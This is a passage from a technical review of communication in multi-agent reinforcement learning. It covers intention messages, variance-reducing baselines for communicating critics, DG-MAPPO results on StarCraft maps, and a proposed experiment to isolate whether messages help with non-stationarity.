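Agents that sent only their previous observation and action did about as well as the silent team. DIAL, TarMAC and ATOC beat the silent team in every task except one, in which four predators had to hunt in pairs. Agents that shared plans did best overall and learned to coordinate in that task too. In two of the predator-prey tasks, Kim and colleagues also tested agents that imagined the future but kept their plans private. These did worse than agents that shared them, so forecasting alone does not explain the whole gain.

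The predators could see the positions of all predators and prey, so little was hidden from them. When every agent sees the full state, messages cannot raise the best possible score. Most of the gain over MADDPG without communication must therefore come from how well the teams learned. This is good evidence that messages can help agents learn to coordinate.

Kim and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about non-stationarity. Both teams had central critics that received all agents' observations and actions, and gradients from every agent's policy helped train the messages. The study did not test whether plans became more useful when teammates' policies changed faster.

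Intention messages are designed to summarise plans, but training still determines their encoding, so its meaning can drift. Jishnuanandh (2025) compares intention messages with a protocol learned end to end and describes intention messages as an engineered inductive bias, meaning that designers build in a useful kind of message so that the agents do not have to discover it.

### The variance that messages add

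Messages can also make learning noisier. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analyse agents whose critics exchange messages during training but whose policies do not. An agent estimates its policy gradient from sampled experience, and it needs more samples when they vary more.

Each critic estimates Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ, m) from the agent's own history hᵢ, its action aᵢ and the messages m it receives. Senders draw their messages at random from a learned distribution, so the same situation can produce different messages. Zhu and colleagues show that, if messages correctly represent everything the senders know, the average over messages equals the value that a central critic would give:

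Q(**h**, **a**) = E[Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ, m)]

Here **h** and **a** contain every agent's history and action. Both kinds of critic therefore give the same gradient on average, but the gradient's variance is at least as high with messages. Suppose a central critic values an action at 0.5, while a communicating critic values it at 0.2 or 0.8, depending on which of two equally likely messages arrives. The communicating critic's value still averages 0.5, but the random message adds a variance of 0.09.

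Zhu and colleagues prove a similar inequality for noisy messages. In both cases the variances can also be equal. If two messages encode exactly the same facts, a perfectly accurate critic should value them equally, so choosing between them would add no variance. Trained critics are imperfect and may value them differently, but the theorems do not determine how much variance this adds.

According to earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite, a central critic's gradients vary at least as much as those from separate local critics without communication. A local critic reduces variance by averaging over what teammates might see and do, but that average goes out of date when their policies change.

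To reduce the variance, Zhu and colleagues subtract a baseline from the critic's estimate. It depends on the message but not on the action:

b(hᵢ, m) = E[QᵢS]/E[S], averaged over agent i's actions

S is the squared length of the gradient of log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). Suppose two actions are equally likely and have the same S. After one message, the critic values them at 0.8 and 0.6, and after another at 0.4 and 0.2. Subtracting the baselines, 0.7 and 0.3, leaves +0.1 and −0.1 in both cases, so the message no longer affects the size of the update. The subtraction doesn't change the average gradient.

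A second correction uses a KL term to pull the non-communicating policy towards actions to which the communicating critic assigns high values. Without this term, the critic has to learn from the experience of a policy that lacks the information in the critic's messages.

Zhu and colleagues added both corrections to GAAC and to IPPO-Comm, a version of IPPO with communicating critics. Both systems won more often with the corrections on all four StarCraft maps tested. The corrected IPPO-Comm was the best system on three maps, and MAT, a method with centralised training, was best on the fourth. At the traffic junction, the corrected GAAC had the highest success rate. Each correction generally helped on its own, but GAAC did better without the KL term on one StarCraft map.

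The table shows how much the size of the gradients varied across eight runs. The figures are standard deviations in hundredths.

| Task | MAPPO | IPPO-Comm | IPPO-Comm, corrected | GAAC | GAAC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1o_10b_vs_1r | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 1.76 | 0.49 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 2.40 | 2.14 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 1.81 | 1.57 | 0.90 | 6.28 | 0.40 |
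| Junction, medium | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.04 |
| Junction, hard | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.67 | <0.01 |

The corrections reduced this variation in every task, but it is less clear that messages caused the variation. IPPO-Comm's gradients varied more in three tasks and less in the other three than those of MAPPO, which has a central critic and no messages. The table also shows variation between whole training runs, whereas the theorems concern variation between samples.

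Zhu and colleagues did not compare against plain IPPO, so the results do not show whether critics that communicate train better policies than critics that do not. Their theorems assume that the critics have correct values for the current policies, so they identify a possible drawback of messages but do not address whether messages help critics adjust as teammates' policies change.

### When several agents are one learner

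In the matching game, suppose the agent plays Left with probability 0.9 and its partner plays Left with probability 0.2, so they match 26% of the time. If each switches to the best response to the other's current policy, the agent will always play Right and the partner will always play Left, so they will never match. If both then switch again, they will swap sides and still never match. Many communication systems avoid much of this problem by training all the agents together.

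A single algorithm that controls both policies can avoid this cycle by choosing the two changes together. The task is stationary for this algorithm because the transition function and rewards are fixed and it controls every policy.

The same applies when one program trains all the agents' networks by passing gradients through their messages, as in CommNet and DIAL. Chu and colleagues likewise describe NeurComm's agents as a single large network during training, although each agent has its own loss. Papoudakis and colleagues classify CommNet's training as decentralised, but note that CommNet assumes access to other agents' hidden layers. If such a system trains more steadily than independent learners, joint training may be the reason, and a jointly trained team that doesn't communicate might do just as well.

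Separate learners can be stable. If they share one reward, use plain policy gradients, learn only from fresh experience and take small steps at the same time, their combined updates follow the gradient of the team's expected return, as a single learner's would. Larger steps, old experience and critics that lag behind the current policies can make the updates deviate from this gradient.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested messages between agents that trained separately. Two robots delivered shelves in a simulated warehouse. Each saw only adjacent cells, and three obstacles moved to random places every 1,000 steps. The robots learned with an actor-critic method, and some also learned to send bits as extra actions.

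Robots that did not communicate delivered an average of 2.16 shelves per episode, compared with 2.12 for robots that learned their messages from reward. The average rose to 2.51 when messages of the same total length also encoded how the latest observation differed from the sender's prediction. Robots whose messages encoded only these prediction errors averaged 2.21. MAPPO, which trained with a central critic, averaged 2.54.

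A learned channel therefore added nothing by itself, even though the robots could see very little. Messages about unexpected observations might also alert an agent to a change in a teammate's policy, but Lee and colleagues tested only changes to the warehouse, such as moved obstacles, additional delivery points and shelves closer to the walls.

### DG-MAPPO: no central critic

Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, give every agent its own policy, critic and graph attention network. In their system, DG-MAPPO, no critic receives the full state. Training works as follows:

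1. At each step, agents exchange vectors with their neighbours for K rounds.
2. Each agent combines the result with its own observation and gives both to its policy and critic.
3. All agents receive the same team reward, or an average of their individual rewards.
4. Each agent updates its networks with PPO, using its own stored experience.
5. Each agent averages the weights of its graph network with those of its neighbours.

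Another term in the training objective encourages neighbours to reach similar final vectors. Averaging the weights should also stop neighbours from drifting towards incompatible codes, as happens when a partner in the matching game swaps its symbols. But averaging partly brings back parameter sharing, so the agents do not learn entirely separately.

Shaik and colleagues compared DG-MAPPO with three methods that use central information during training. The table gives win rates on five of the ten StarCraft maps.

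| Map | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT-Dec | DG-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 88.2% | 77.5% | 83.1% | 88.7% |
| 25m | 100.0% | 95.0% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| MMM2 | 81.8% | 88.8% | 91.2% | 98.9% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.4% | 76.2% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 91.9% |

DG-MAPPO's largest lead over the best rival was 7.7 points, on MMM2. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, its lead of 6.6 points was smaller than its standard deviation of 10.7. On the other five maps, it matched the best rival or led by at most 2.5 points.

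These results suggest that agents can learn good policies without a central critic if they communicate, but they do not show that the messages reduced non-stationarity. DG-MAPPO may have won more often because its agents had more information, since they could communicate during battles and the teams it was compared with did not. Every agent can also tell from the shared reward how the whole team is doing. StarCraft provides this reward, but in other settings agents might have to exchange their individual rewards to calculate it.

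The comparison has other weaknesses. Shaik and colleagues took the StarCraft results for the competing methods from earlier papers and did not rerun the experiments, so training conditions may have differed. Many of these maps are also a poor test of communication, because agents can win them while ignoring their observations. The tests of DG-MAPPO's components vary the attention, the number of hops and the term that aligns neighbours' vectors, but none removes the messages altogether.

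To test the number of hops, Shaik and colleagues cut the range from 9 units to 4 on two maps.

| Map | 1 hop | Half as many hops as agents | As many hops as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z, 6 agents | 77.1% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| MMM2, 10 agents | 90.6% | 92.7% | 93.1% |

Extra hops helped a little, but the gains were smaller than the standard deviations on 6h_vs_8z and similar to them on MMM2. Each agent was still directly linked to about half the team, so even one hop gave it much of the available information. Extra hops made more difference in a simulated running robot whose six joints were separate agents and could communicate only with adjacent joints. Agents learned faster with three hops than with one, and with six they outperformed the centrally trained methods.

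### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A decisive experiment would use a task in which every agent sees the full state. Messages could not raise the best possible score, so any lasting improvement would have to come from better learning. Each agent would need its own policy and critic, and agents could not exchange gradients or weights. The versions with and without communication would also need the same reward, memory and tuning.

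The experimenter would then vary how much the teammates change. This is difficult if everyone learns together, because messages may alter how the teammates learn, and the two versions would soon face different teammates. Instead, the experimenter could save the teammates' policies throughout one training run and use them to train new agents under two conditions:

- **Changing teammates.** The new agent trains with the saved policies in their original order.
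- **Frozen teammates.** The new agent trains with one saved policy throughout. The experimenter repeats this with policies from many stages of the original run.

Under each condition, one new agent would receive messages and another would not. The part of the benefit that depends on changing teammates is

(score with messages − score without), changing teammates − (score with messages − score without), frozen teammates

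For example, if messages raise the score from 58 to 72 with changing teammates and from 76 to 80 with frozen ones, the gain is 14 − 4 = 10 points larger with changing teammates. If the gains are equal, messages may help training in general, but there is no evidence that they help with non-stationarity.

Repeating the test with fingerprints, plans and learned messages would show which content matters. Shared observations would be a control, since they add nothing when every agent already sees the full state. To measure the harm from a changing protocol, the experimenter could give the teammates separate networks for actions and messages, then hold the message network fixed while the action network changes. If the new agent learns better than it does when both networks change, the changing protocol was making its task harder.

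Sending messages only to the critic would show how much of the gain comes from better training alone. A final run would still need all agents to learn together, because saved policies cannot adapt to the new agent as learning teammates would.
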